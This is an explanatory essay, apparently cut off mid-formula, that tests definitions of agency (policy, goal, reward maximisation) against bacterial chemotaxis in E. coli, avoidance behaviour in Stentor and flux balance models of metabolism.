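# Definitions of agency tested on bacteria, slime moulds and organisations

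## What does it mean to ask whether a bacterium is an agent?

An agent is, roughly, something that acts in an environment for goals of its own. People are agents, and on most accounts dogs are too. Biologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists also apply the word to cells, firms and robots, but they disagree about what a thing has to be or do to count as an agent. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) find no consensus on when a system that merely organises itself or pursues a goal becomes an agent.

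John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the mathematics of agency, considers some very basic questions about the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* unsolved, including whether it is an agent, whether it has a model of the world, and whether it has a utility function, meaning a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes it prefers. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's episode 15, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that biologists describe the bacterium as collecting information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions. But they model it with equations for how the cell's state changes over time, with some feedback loops, and no term in them stands for a goal or a belief. Wentworth knows of no method for getting from the equations to the goals.

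In *What Is Your Question?*, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2002) raised the same difficulty from the perspective of physics. He observed that people say bacteria swim up a glucose gradient to get food, yet physics contains only happenings and no "doings", and the bacterium is just a physical system.

### System, boundary, policy, goal

A system is whatever part of the world someone has picked out to study. Its environment is the rest of the world, or at least the part that affects the system or is affected by it, and the boundary is the line between them. For a bacterium, the cell membrane is the natural boundary. A company's boundary is harder to draw, because its staff go home at night and its suppliers may matter more to what it does than its own buildings.

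An observer can draw a boundary almost anywhere. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, give the example of a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp, which someone may call a "workplace" although no force or process holds them together. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which belongs with the person for some activities and with the outside world for others. They conclude that nobody can settle whether something is an agent without first making choices of this kind. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises the objection, in a footnote, that agency would then be a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

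Some boundaries are less arbitrary than others, though. In the online discussion under the post *We are confused about agency*, one participant gave the example of a chair standing on a floor. The bonds between molecules are weaker where the chair meets the floor than within either one, regardless of who describes the room. That seems right, and a cell membrane marks a similar boundary. But finding such a boundary only identifies an object and doesn't establish whether it is an agent.

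A policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, that maps everything a system has received and done so far to what it does next. The lecture notes *Agents*, which follow a standard textbook, call much the same thing the "agent function" and define it as a map from the complete history of what an agent has perceived to an action. A thermostat has a simple policy of turning the heat on below the set temperature and off above it. The bacterium's policy is nearly as simple. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Even a rock has a policy in this sense, because it rolls when pushed, so having a policy is not enough to make something an agent.

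That leaves the goal, which is harder to attribute. A goal is an outcome that a system's activity is for, so that missing it counts as a failure. The thermostat's 20 degrees looks like a goal, but it belongs to whoever set the dial. Much of the disagreement about agency is about whether reaching sugar is any more the bacterium's own goal than 20 degrees is the thermostat's.

### The textbook definitions

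*Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig 1995), the most widely used textbook in its field, defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that if taking in an input is perceiving and giving out an output is acting, every computer program is an agent. A rock would then be an agent too. Russell and Norvig add that a rational agent takes the action that will make it most successful, but they admit that this leaves open how and when to judge success. A bacterium might succeed by finding sugar in the next minute, by dividing within the hour, or by having descendants next year, and these may require different behaviour.

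Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They define an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because the cheques it prints do not normally change its later inputs and because it runs once and stops. But "agenda" means the same as "goal", and "own" adds little, since they accept an agenda that a designer has built in. They concede that a thermostat and a bacterium both satisfy every clause.

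Kauffman (2003), in *Molecular autonomous agents*, began from a phrase with the same weakness. He described an autonomous agent as a physical system "able to act on its own behalf", and his example was again a bacterium swimming up a glucose gradient. Unusually, he then replaced the phrase with a definition in terms of physics and chemistry. His tentative definition is a system that can reproduce itself and perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle, a sequence of steps in which it takes in energy, does work and returns to its starting state. This definition contains no psychological words, but nothing in it obviously captures "behalf" any more.

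Barandiaran and colleagues reviewed eight such definitions and judged many of them incomplete because they rely on sensing, action and goals as if these were already understood. In their view, explaining what an action is and explaining what an agent is are parallel tasks, and doing one does not accomplish the other. Intuition soon becomes unreliable in their borderline cases, which include a bird gliding on the wind, a simple protocell pumping ions across its membrane, and the tremor of a patient with Parkinson's disease.

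### More exact proposals

Stricter definitions swap the loose words for something that a researcher could in principle calculate or check. They differ over what that something is.

- Reward: an agent is a system whose behaviour makes the expected total of some reward function, a rule that scores states or histories, as large as possible.
- Prediction: an agent is a system whose present state carries information about what comes next, either in its environment or in its own future.
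- Surprisal: an agent is a system that keeps itself in the states that are probable for a thing of its kind, and so keeps low a quantity called surprisal, which is high when an observation is improbable.
- Representation: an agent is a system with internal states that stand for things outside it and can be wrong about them.

Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a system that keeps itself in existence by regulating how it interacts with its environment. On another definition, which descends from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", an agent is simply anything whose behaviour people predict well by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Unlike their rivals, neither definition bases agency on a single quantity or a special kind of inner state.

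These families of definitions overlap. In the lecture *First-principles definitions of agents*, which covers nine formal proposals, Baltieri (2023) groups the surprisal definition with some of the prediction and reward definitions because they all treat a system as if it were an agent and leave agency "in the eye of the beholder". Baltieri contrasts these with causal definitions, which aim to identify a property of the system itself. One causal definition defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

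### Six cases and four tests

A rock, a thermostat, a bacterium, a slime mould, an ant colony and a company make a useful range for testing a definition. Everything a rock does can be described without mentioning goals. A thermostat corrects deviations from a target, but someone else chose that target. A bacterium has no designer and no nerves. The slime moulds used in laboratory maze experiments are also single cells, but they are giant, have many nuclei and spread over a surface as a network of tubes. The parts of an ant colony are themselves candidates for agency, and the parts of a company are people, whose agency nobody doubts.

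There is agreement that people and dogs are agents and that a rock is not. Whether a thermostat or a company is an agent is disputed, so a surprising verdict on either does not by itself make a definition fail. A definition should, however, include the clear agents, exclude the clear non-agents, allow for the possibility that a given system is not an agent, and explain something that the system's mechanism alone does not.

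Kauffman's tentative definition excludes some clear agents because it requires an agent to be able to reproduce. A mule and a woman of eighty cannot reproduce, but both act on their own behalf.

Far more proposals have failed because they count non-agents as agents. López-Díaz and Gershenson object to definitions based on stability because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. A commenter under *We are confused about agency* took this further and asked whether anyone can rule out that physics itself is an agent whose goal is the least action. Physicists can derive the paths of moving bodies from the rule that a quantity called action is as small as possible, so a definition based only on optimising something does not readily exclude physics.

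Requiring that a definition could be false of a system is different from requiring that it exclude rocks. A definition that restricts agency to living things excludes rocks by stipulation, but it can still fit every living thing whatever that thing does. Abel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rock whose goal is "convincing all observers that it is a rock". The rock never fails, so ascribing this goal to it is uninformative. Franklin and Graesser's definition does better here than their thermostat example might suggest. Under their definition, a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in a dark room, which is an odd result but one that can be checked.

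The hardest demand is that agency explain more than the mechanism does, and some biologists doubt that anything meets it. Arguments that some things do usually start from animals. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, imagines dropping a cannonball and a pigeon from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws predict the cannonball's path. They also apply to the pigeon, but assuming that it does not want to hit the ground gives a better prediction of where it will go. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, sets two requirements for any scientific account of agency. It must show that explanations need agency in this way, and it must give agency a place among causes.

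In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) reject the claim that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain agency. They find it theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha makes a milder criticism in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, saying that agency often "seems no more than a fancy synonym" for plasticity, the capacity of organisms to respond in different ways, which biologists have always known about. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whom DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, replies in the same article that by agency she means a physical outcome of natural processes, without conscious desire or intention, and that its presence across living things is a testable hypothesis.

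Describing what a pigeon wants is useful partly because nobody can compute what its brain will do, and the description might stop being useful once somebody could. The pigeon therefore doesn't settle whether such descriptions do more than make up for missing knowledge. Researchers know most of the parts involved in a bacterium's swimming and what each does. If "it is trying to reach the sugar" still adds something to that account, it can't be because they don't know how the swimming works.

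### Why start with simple cases, and whether a definition is needed

A definition of agency tested only on people can rely on what they say about their own intentions. Bacteria can't report intentions, which is the main reason to start with them. They are also simple enough to analyse, up to a point. *E. coli* has about 4,400 genes, compared with about 25,000 in a human, but Wentworth warns that even this makes a dynamical system too large for anyone to understand just by looking at it. We can see clearly how the cell pursues sugar, but not how all of it works.

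Wentworth also argues that clues to the right mathematics for ideal agents come from studying real ones, not from searching through theorems at random. He treats an ideal agent as a limiting case, which a human approaches more closely than *E. coli* does, and *E. coli* more closely than a rock. He said on AXRP that when a real agent does not fit the theory, the mismatch is a strong hint that something is wrong with the theory. This argument presupposes that the bacterium is on the scale at all, which a sceptic need not accept.

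Others think the search for a definition is a mistake. *We are confused about agency* takes its title from a slogan common among AI safety researchers who study the theory of agents, and puts the chance that the slogan is simply wrong at about 65 per cent. It compares agency to life. Living things share some principles, such as Darwinian evolution, and some machinery, such as DNA, but otherwise work in many different ways. Agency, likewise, may have no single elegant theory. One critic in the comments accepted the comparison but replied that a biologist who could name many species and had never heard of evolution or gene regulatory networks would still have been confused about life. Another argued that the existing theory, on which agents maximise expected utility, has enough anomalies to suggest that a better one is waiting to be found, as was true of physics before Einstein. The author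 answered that physics is a poor guide, because nothing guarantees a tidy theory of agents with limited powers of reasoning.

Further down, a participant called agents "an empirical cluster", things that share properties such as learning and planning, and did not expect a precise definition to be possible or necessary. Someone had asked which items on a list were agents. The participant judged a thermostat to be a very weak agent or none, and counted a steered rocket, a nematode worm, an ant swarm and Amazon as agents, but not evolution by natural selection. For the United Kingdom, the participant found the idea of agency only sometimes useful. The list included the membrane of *E. coli* but not the whole cell. The participant explained the verdict on the membrane by saying that it does several loosely connected jobs that make sense only as part of the bacterium.

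Most of these answers are sensible, but the cluster view is weak because it gives reasons for hardly any of them. Someone who thinks that Amazon and the United Kingdom belong together has no reasoning to check. The reply in the thread was that intuitions about agents are strong but hard to make rigorous, and that people get confused when they try. Giving up the attempt would avoid the confusion but lose the benefits of rigour.

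The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Russell and Norvig offered their notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization", and Franklin and Graesser wrote theirs in a mathematical style but expected it to fail in borderline cases. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who thinks all living organisms can act as causes in their own right, told Quanta Magazine that he is also wary of all-or-none criteria. None of the four tests requires a sharp boundary, so a definition can pass them even if it leaves the thermostat in doubt or makes agency a matter of degree. It only has to classify the rock and the dog correctly, and someone has to be able to say what would count against it.

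## What can a single cell do, and how does it do it?

Chemotaxis is the movement of a cell up or down a chemical gradient. Chemotaxis in *E. coli* is one of the best-understood behaviours in biology. When researchers say that the cell "senses", "compares" or "remembers", each word refers to a known chemical process.

### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* is about a thousandth of a millimetre across. It swims with about six thin spiral filaments called flagella, each turned by a rotary motor in the cell wall. The motors run on protons flowing into the cell, which spends energy pumping them out again. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curved path called a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments work independently and the cell tumbles, going almost nowhere. It then starts another run in a more or less random direction.

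*A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) gives an average of about one second for a run and a tenth of a second for a tumble, close to the figures from a 1972 study that tracked 35 cells. *Characterization and Control of the Run-and-Tumble Dynamics of Escherichia Coli* (Kurzthaler, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which averaged over at least 10,000 cells, gives longer times of 2.39 seconds for runs and 0.38 seconds for tumbles, with a mean speed of 16 micrometres per second. In both the 1972 and 2022 studies, cells spent about 86 per cent of their time running.

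A cell this small cannot hold a course, because collisions with water molecules can turn it by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds. It also cannot find the gradient by comparing its front with its back. Berg explains that a moving cell always absorbs more molecules at the front, so this comparison would favour any direction it swam in. The cell has to compare the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago instead.

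Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, showed that bacteria respond to changes in concentration over time. They moved *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, suddenly from one uniform concentration of attractant to another, so that there was no difference between the front and back of the cell. A drop in concentration made the cells tumble, and a rise made them swim unusually smoothly. Berg describes a later experiment in which an enzyme produced attractant throughout the liquid, and runs in every direction became longer.

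The cell therefore changes how long it keeps going, but its next direction is random, so it never steers towards anything. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a review of the subject, notes that "chemokinesis" would be a more accurate name for this behaviour, although nearly everyone calls it chemotaxis.

### From receptor to motor

The process starts at receptors, proteins that span the cell membrane and bind particular chemicals outside the cell. One kind detects the amino acid serine, another detects aspartate, and others respond to sugars such as ribose and galactose or to short chains of amino acids.

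Inside the cell, the receptors control CheA, a kinase, which is an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. CheA attaches them to a small protein called CheY. CheY carrying a phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which makes the cell tumble. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate. When attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries a phosphate, and the current run tends to last longer. After a large change in concentration, the motors respond within about 0.2 seconds.

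Deleting genes confirms these roles. Cells without CheY cannot tumble, and cells without CheZ tumble constantly. Kurzthaler and colleagues deleted the gene for CheZ and added back a copy that a chemical switches on. Increasing the dose of the chemical took the cells from constant tumbling to smooth swimming and made their runs about a hundred times longer, but hardly changed their speed.

With only these parts, a cell would respond to the amount of attractant around it and not to whether the amount was rising. It would keep making long runs anywhere rich in aspartate, even while swimming out of the rich area. A slower process prevents this. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, and the enzyme CheB removes them. After attractant reduces CheA's activity, methyl groups build up until the activity returns to its previous level. The cell then tumbles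 at its usual rate in the new concentration and can respond to the next change.

The number of methyl groups serves as the cell's memory. It lags a few seconds behind the concentration outside, so CheA's activity depends on the difference between the current concentration and this record of the recent past. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) tested mutants that had neither CheR nor CheB. The mutants reacted to the past second much as normal cells do, but did not compare it with the seconds before. They had still not adapted 12 seconds after a small step in concentration.

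### How a random walk becomes a climb

To measure the comparison, Berg and colleagues fixed a cell to glass by one flagellum, so that the motor turned the whole cell body. They then gave the cell a very short pulse of attractant. The chance that the motor was turning anticlockwise rose, returned to normal after about a second, fell below normal, and recovered after another three seconds. Plotted against time, the rise and the dip had equal areas.

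We can use this curve to calculate the response to any small stimulus. Concentrations in the past second count positively, those in the three seconds before it count negatively, and the weights add up to zero. Roughly, the cell responds to the average over the last second minus the average over the previous three. In a constant concentration, however high, the result is zero. If the concentration rises by one unit per second, the two averages equal the concentrations 0.5 and 2.5 seconds ago, so the result is two units and the run is likely to continue.

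The memory has to be about this length. Random fluctuations in how many molecules arrive would make an average over a shorter time unreliable. If the memory were much longer, the cell would tumble several times before finishing the comparison, and the result would apply to a direction it was no longer taking.

A small bias in run length is enough for a cell to climb a gradient. Suppose a cell swims only up or down the gradient, at 20 micrometres per second. Its runs last 1.2 seconds going up and 1 second going down, and each tumble takes 0.1 seconds. One run each way, with two tumbles, takes 2.4 seconds. The cell goes up 24 micrometres and down 20, a net gain of 4, so it climbs at about 1.7 micrometres per second, or 8 per cent of its swimming speed. Berg reports the same drift from a simulation of 100 cells swimming in three dimensions for ten minutes each. Most runs in the simulation are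 at an angle to the gradient, so runs straight up it have to lengthen by more than a fifth to produce this drift.

Accounts differ on what happens when a cell swims in the wrong direction. Berg found that cells don't respond to gradual decreases in attractant, so runs down the gradient keep their normal length. He called *E. coli* an "optimist" because of this. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) describes cells as tumbling sooner when conditions do not improve. The cell climbs the gradient in either case. But the policy of swimming while the sugar rises and tumbling when it falls is at best a summary of average behaviour, because many runs up the gradient end early and many runs down it continue.

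### How much information the cell obtains

Information theory can measure how little information the cell has. One bit is the information gained by answering a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, such as whether the current run is heading up the gradient. An ideal swimmer that answered this question before every tumble would need about one bit per second.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how quickly real cells obtain information about a gradient. The relevant signal is the rate at which the logarithm of the concentration changes along the cell's path, which in a steady gradient depends only on the cell's own swimming. The researchers therefore tracked free-swimming cells to measure the signals their swimming produces. They then held 442 cells still, raised or lowered the attractant concentration by 10 per cent,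 and measured CheA's activity using fluorescent labels on CheY and CheZ. They also recorded how much this activity fluctuated in 262 cells under constant conditions. They used the three measurements to calculate the rate at which information about the gradient reaches CheA.

A cell obtains information at a rate of 0.22*g*² bits per second, where *g* is the steepness of the gradient, roughly the fractional change in concentration per millimetre. In the gradients used to measure climbing, *g* ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, so the rate was between 0.002 and 0.035 bits per second. Even in the steepest of these, a cell needs nearly half a minute to obtain one bit. It tumbles many times in that period, so during any single run its chemistry provides little information about whether it is moving up or down the gradient.

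They also derived the fastest climb that a given amount of information allows:

*v* / *v*₀ ≤ *F* √(*I* ln 2 / 12*D*)

Here *v* is the speed up the gradient, *v*₀ the swimming speed, *I* the information rate in bits per second and *D* a measure of how quickly random collisions turn the cell. *F* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how often and how sharply the cell tumbles, and for a typical cell it is 0.53. Because of the square root, a cell needs four times the information to climb twice as fast, but even a hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb at about 6 per cent of the swimming speed.

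The real cells swam at 22.6 micrometres per second and climbed the gradient at 4.3*g*, or between 0.4 and 1.7 micrometres per second. That climbing speed is 66 per cent of the maximum possible with the information that reached CheA. Most of the information that reaches CheA is therefore relevant to climbing, and the cell uses it.

Much less of the information outside the cell gets that far. In 1977 Berg and the physicist Edward Purcell worked out how accurately a cell could measure a concentration if the random arrival of molecules were its only source of error, and they argued that bacteria come close to this limit. Biophysicists accepted the argument for nearly fifty years. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, then compared real cells with the limit directly. They calculated what an ideal cell could learn about the gradient by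 registering every aspartate molecule that arrived at its receptor cluster, about 120,000 a second at a concentration of one micromole per litre. *E. coli* obtained at most about 1.4 per cent as much information in shallow gradients, and about 10 per cent in the steepest one. The figure is higher there because even a poor sensor does fairly well in a steep gradient and perfect counting adds less, not because the cell senses better.

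A cell can climb a gradient without reliably detecting the change in concentration within a single run, because the small biases of many runs add up. Berg and Purcell had assumed that the cell must detect the change reliably in one run. Simulated cells in the 2025 paper climbed a gradient whose signal was about 35 times weaker, relative to the noise, than Berg and Purcell's condition requires.

By the square-root rule, a cell with a hundredth of the available information climbs at about a tenth of the speed it otherwise could. Nobody knows why natural selection has not closed this gap. Mattingly and colleagues suggest that one receptor cluster has to cope with many chemicals over a wide range of concentrations, or that a better sensor would use more energy than it helped the cell gain. Endres adds that cells may not need the missing information, and that noisy swimming may even help them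 explore places where food is patchy. Endres also wants more detailed biochemical simulations, since the result depends heavily on information-theoretic formulas.

The two results matter for any definition of an agent as something that does as well as possible. *E. coli* performs fairly close to the limit set by the information in its CheA activity, but far below the limit set by the information available from the molecules at its surface. Whether its behaviour counts as optimal therefore depends on which of its limitations are taken as given.

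### Ordered responses in *Stentor*

*E. coli* can only run or tumble. *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism large enough to see with the naked eye, is also a single cell but can do more. It usually anchors itself to algal debris and draws in food with beating hairs called cilia. In the early 1900s, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings repeatedly squirted an irritating powder at it and reported that it first bent away, then altered the beat of its cilia, then contracted onto its anchor, and finally let go and swam off.

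Biologists later dismissed this account because a team in 1967 could not reproduce it. That team could not obtain *S. roeseli* and used *Stentor coeruleus* instead, which prefers to swim and swam away as soon as they disturbed it. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, repeated the experiment with *S. roeseli*. Jennings's powder rarely had any effect, so they used pulses of tiny plastic beads in a solution of sodium azide, a toxic preservative, and filmed the results.

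Few cells went through the whole sequence, but the order was not random. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent or altered their cilia at some point. Among cells that both contracted and showed one of these milder responses, the milder response came first in 40 of 44 cases, compared with about 22 expected if the two orders were equally likely.

The last step was different. The number of cells still attached roughly halved with each contraction, as it would if a fair coin toss decided whether each cell left. The estimated chance of leaving was 0.50, regardless of how many times the cell had already contracted. The order of the responses suggests that something in the cell changes as the disturbance continues, but there is no sign that a count of past contractions affects whether it leaves.

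Dexter and colleagues call this sequence a form of decision-making in which the organism "changes its mind", and they equate the capacity for such decisions with agency. A simpler explanation is possible, in which the cell has a fixed threshold for each response and bends at a low dose and contracts at a higher one, without any change of mind. They gave each new pulse when the cell seemed to have settled, not on a fixed schedule, and they acknowledge that azide may have built up over several pulses. The coin-toss result counts somewhat against this explanation for the final step, since a growing dose should have made leaving more likely each time. But several contractions often followed a single pulse, so their number is only a rough guide to the dose.

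The experiments also included no period for watching undisturbed cells. Before the first pulse, cells in 10 of 70 observations already showed one of the four behaviours, nearly always bending or a change in the cilia. Only one of these observations included a contraction, and an accidental pulse may have caused it. Contraction and detachment are therefore much better evidence of a response to the beads than bending is.

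### What these cells have, and what nobody has found in them

*E. coli* has sensors for particular chemicals, a memory lasting seconds, motors that use energy to move it, and a regulatory loop that restores its sensitivity after each change. *Stentor* has several responses and tends to use the mild ones first. Any definition of agency has to fit these facts about mechanism and behaviour.

Nobody has found a separate reward signal in *E. coli*, meaning a quantity that registers how well things have turned out and adjusts the cell's policy accordingly. Berg jokingly calls the internal quantity that sets the chance of a tumble "happiness", but it affects only what the cell does next, not its policy. Nor does it track whether the cell has been fed. In 1969 experiments reproduced in Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* (2021), Julius Adler put thin tubes of various chemicals into a suspension of *E. coli*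 and counted the cells that swam in. Mutants without the genes for using galactose still gathered in the galactose. Normal cells ignored glycerol and pyruvate, although they can live on either. For these chemicals, the cell responds to the molecule itself, not to any benefit from it, although some other forms of chemotaxis do depend on metabolism.

There is no sign of a stored map either. The methyl groups record roughly what the concentration was a few seconds ago, but not where the cell was or which way it was facing. A cell that has left a rich patch can return to it only by climbing the gradient again. No one has found a step at which the cell compares possible courses of action. The known pathway changes only the chance of a tumble, and the direction that follows is largely random.

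The evidence for these absences is stronger in *E. coli* than in *Stentor*. The bacterium's pathway is short, and biologists have deleted its genes one at a time and watched how each loss affects swimming, so another system for scoring outcomes or storing places would be hard to miss. *Stentor* and the slime mould *Physarum* can also learn to ignore a stimulus. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, a review of such cells, concludes that the mechanisms behind their more complex behaviour are still largely unclear. Nobody yet knows what produces the order of *Stentor*'s responses, so it is too early to say what the cell lacks.

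## Does a bacterium maximise a reward?

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with learning from rewards, has an exact account of what it is to act for a goal. A reward function *r* gives a number to each pair of a history and an action, where the history is everything the system has received and done so far. A policy π can then expect the total reward

*V*(π) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

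Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. On this definition, a system is an agent if there is some reward function for which no other policy has a higher *V* than the system's own.

Whether a cell maximises reward can depend on the discount factor, γ. Suppose a cell can stay put and take in one unit of sugar per second indefinitely, or swim for ten seconds without feeding and then take in two units per second. Swimming gives a larger discounted total only if γ¹⁰ is more than one half, so γ must be above about 0.93. A cell that stays put therefore maximises its discounted sugar intake if γ is 0.9, but not if γ is 0.95.

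### Everything maximises something

As it stands, the definition excludes no system. For any system, we can define a reward of 1 for each action its policy allows after a given history and 0 for any other action. The system then earns 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can earn, so its policy is optimal. A reward that is always 0 also makes every system a maximiser, because all policies earn the same amount.

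Both proofs apply to a rock that rolls when pushed. They also apply to *E. coli*, even though it tumbles at random, because its policy allows running and tumbling, so either one earns the reward.

Simple restrictions on the reward don't help much. Banning constant rewards removes only the second proof, while requiring the reward to depend on the environment and not on the system's own actions removes the first. But a reward that is 1 only when the sun is shining meets both restrictions, and since a bacterium cannot affect the sun, anything it does is optimal.

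A participant in an online discussion of agency made a similar point about a pot of boiling water, conjecturing that vapour bubbles maximising their volume are not qualitatively different from bacteria climbing a sugar gradient in search of food. The comparison is hard to dismiss because both descriptions fit what usually happens. But if volume is the reward, a bubble can fail to maximise it. In a kettle that has not yet boiled, bubbles form on the hot base, rise into cooler water and collapse. Someone could reply that the bubbles had no means of staying down, but by that standard everything maximises its reward as well as it can.

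Julius Adler's experiments are evidence against food as the bacterium's reward. Cells ignored some foods, and mutants gathered in a sugar they could not use. The results also support the method of fixing the reward in advance, since doing so lets an experiment refute the hypothesis.

### Growth as the reward

Growth is an obvious candidate, and metabolism is a good place to test it because biologists know most of the reactions involved. The usual method is flux balance analysis, where a flux is the rate of one reaction. A cell that is growing steadily must make each intermediate substance as fast as it uses it up, so each substance gives one linear equation in the fluxes. Many combinations of fluxes satisfy all the equations. A computer finds the combination that maximises some objective, usually the amount of new cell material per unit of food. This objective plays the part of the reward,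 and the method doesn't require knowing how the cell controls its enzymes.

In *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution to achieve in silico predicted optimal growth* (2002), Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson compared a model's predictions of optimal growth with the behaviour of living cells. On malate, an organic acid, the cells took up food and oxygen in the predicted proportions, but on glycerol the proportions were far from optimal. The researchers then kept cells growing on glycerol for 40 days, or about 700 generations, by repeatedly moving a sample to fresh medium. The growth rate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, which cut the doubling time from three hours to about an hour and a quarter. By then the uptake rates had moved to the predicted optimum, though nobody had adjusted the model to fit the results. A second population reached nearly the same state by a different path, and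 another 300 generations brought no further change.

This is an impressive prediction about evolution, but it does not support the idea that each cell maximises its growth. On the first day the cells grew at less than half the rate their descendants would reach, and they did not speed up their own growth. Ibarra and colleagues suggest that the strain had never had to compete for survival on glycerol. Over the 40 days, mutants that happened to grow faster replaced slower cells.

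"Optimal" here also means optimal only for given uptake rates, which the model does not predict. The cells on malate, which the model classed as optimal from the start, still increased their growth rate by 19 per cent over 500 generations by taking in malate and oxygen faster. *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism* (2013) notes that most of the improvement in two other experiments also came from increased uptake. It found that the method predicts evolution better the further a strain starts from the optimum.

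Other bacteria fit less well. *Lactobacillus plantarum*, which ferments vegetables, turns glucose into lactate even when glucose is scarce. Teusink, Wiersma and colleagues (2009) explain in *Understanding the Adaptive Growth Strategy of Lactobacillus plantarum by In Silico Optimisation* that flux balance analysis predicts a different mix of products, which would give the cell a higher yield. One possible reason is that a cell sharing its food with neighbours does better by eating fast and wastefully than by making the most of each molecule. If so, growth per unit of food is the wrong reward to assume.

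Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer (2007), in *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli*, tested 11 candidate objectives against fluxes measured under six growth conditions. The measurements came from earlier experiments that followed a heavy form of carbon through the cell. The researchers tried each objective alone and with eight different sets of extra constraints, making 99 combinations. Their model had 98 reactions, but the splits at ten branch points were enough to determine all the fluxes.

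No objective was best under all six conditions. When glucose was plentiful and the cells had oxygen or nitrate to respire with, the best objective was the production of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, divided by the sum of all the squared fluxes. This favours getting energy with little enzyme. When food was scarce, the same objective was "basically useless" without extra constraints, and the best predictions came from maximising the yield of ATP or of new cell material per unit of glucose.

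Much of the difference came from acetate. Cells with plenty of glucose and oxygen sent 58 per cent of one key intermediate into acetate, whereas cells short of glucose sent none. The well-fed cells excreted the acetate even though it still contained usable energy. A cell that maximised its yield would not waste food this way, and the model, when set to maximise yield, predicted the waste only when the researchers adjusted its oxygen limit to fit.

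Two further results from Schuetz and colleagues show how easily a reward can seem to fit. With the right constraints, even poor objectives gave accurate predictions for some conditions. When the cells had neither oxygen nor nitrate, the network had so little freedom that almost any objective led to the same fluxes. Every objective therefore did well in that condition, which is no evidence for any of them.

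*Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism* (2012), a follow-up from the same laboratory, covered nine species of bacteria. It found that their fluxes lie close to the best available trade-offs between three objectives: a high yield of ATP, a high yield of cell material and a low total flux. In these trade-offs, no objective can improve unless another gets worse. The paper proposed that cells also avoid fluxes that would need a large adjustment when conditions change.

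A trade-off between objectives is compatible with a single reward, because in models of this kind every best trade-off maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. But the 2007 results suggest that the weights would have to change with the growth conditions. An observer who may choose new weights for each condition regains some of the freedom that made the two-line proofs possible.

### The average case or the worst case

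Chemotaxis seems to offer a simpler reward, the amount of attractant the cell encounters. But a cell may encounter many chemical environments, and the response that does best on average need not do best in the worst environment. Suppose response A brings in 10 units of attractant in a stable gradient and 1 unit in a fluctuating one, while response B brings in 6 and 4. If three quarters of gradients are stable, A averages 7.75 units and B averages 5.5. A system that maximises expected reward uses A. A system that protects itself against the worst case uses B, which game theorists call the maximin strategy, because B's minimum is 4 units rather than 1.

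*E. coli* appears to use a maximin strategy. *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response* (Celani and Vergassola, 2010) concludes that the response measured in experiments ensures the highest minimum uptake of attractant, whatever the chemical field. The seminar summary *Bacterial chemotaxis as a game against nature* presents the same result as a game in which the cell's opponent chooses the field.

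This would explain why the cell's weights on past concentrations add up to zero. A cell without that balance would do badly in some fields because it would keep swimming out of rich areas. The balance does the cell no harm in a uniform field.

Marzen (2025), in *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states, and resource-rational maximiners*, treats bacteria as an exception to a general theory of what organisms do. On the theory, an organism maximises

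*V* − β*I*(*s*; *a*) − λ*I*(*h*; *s*)

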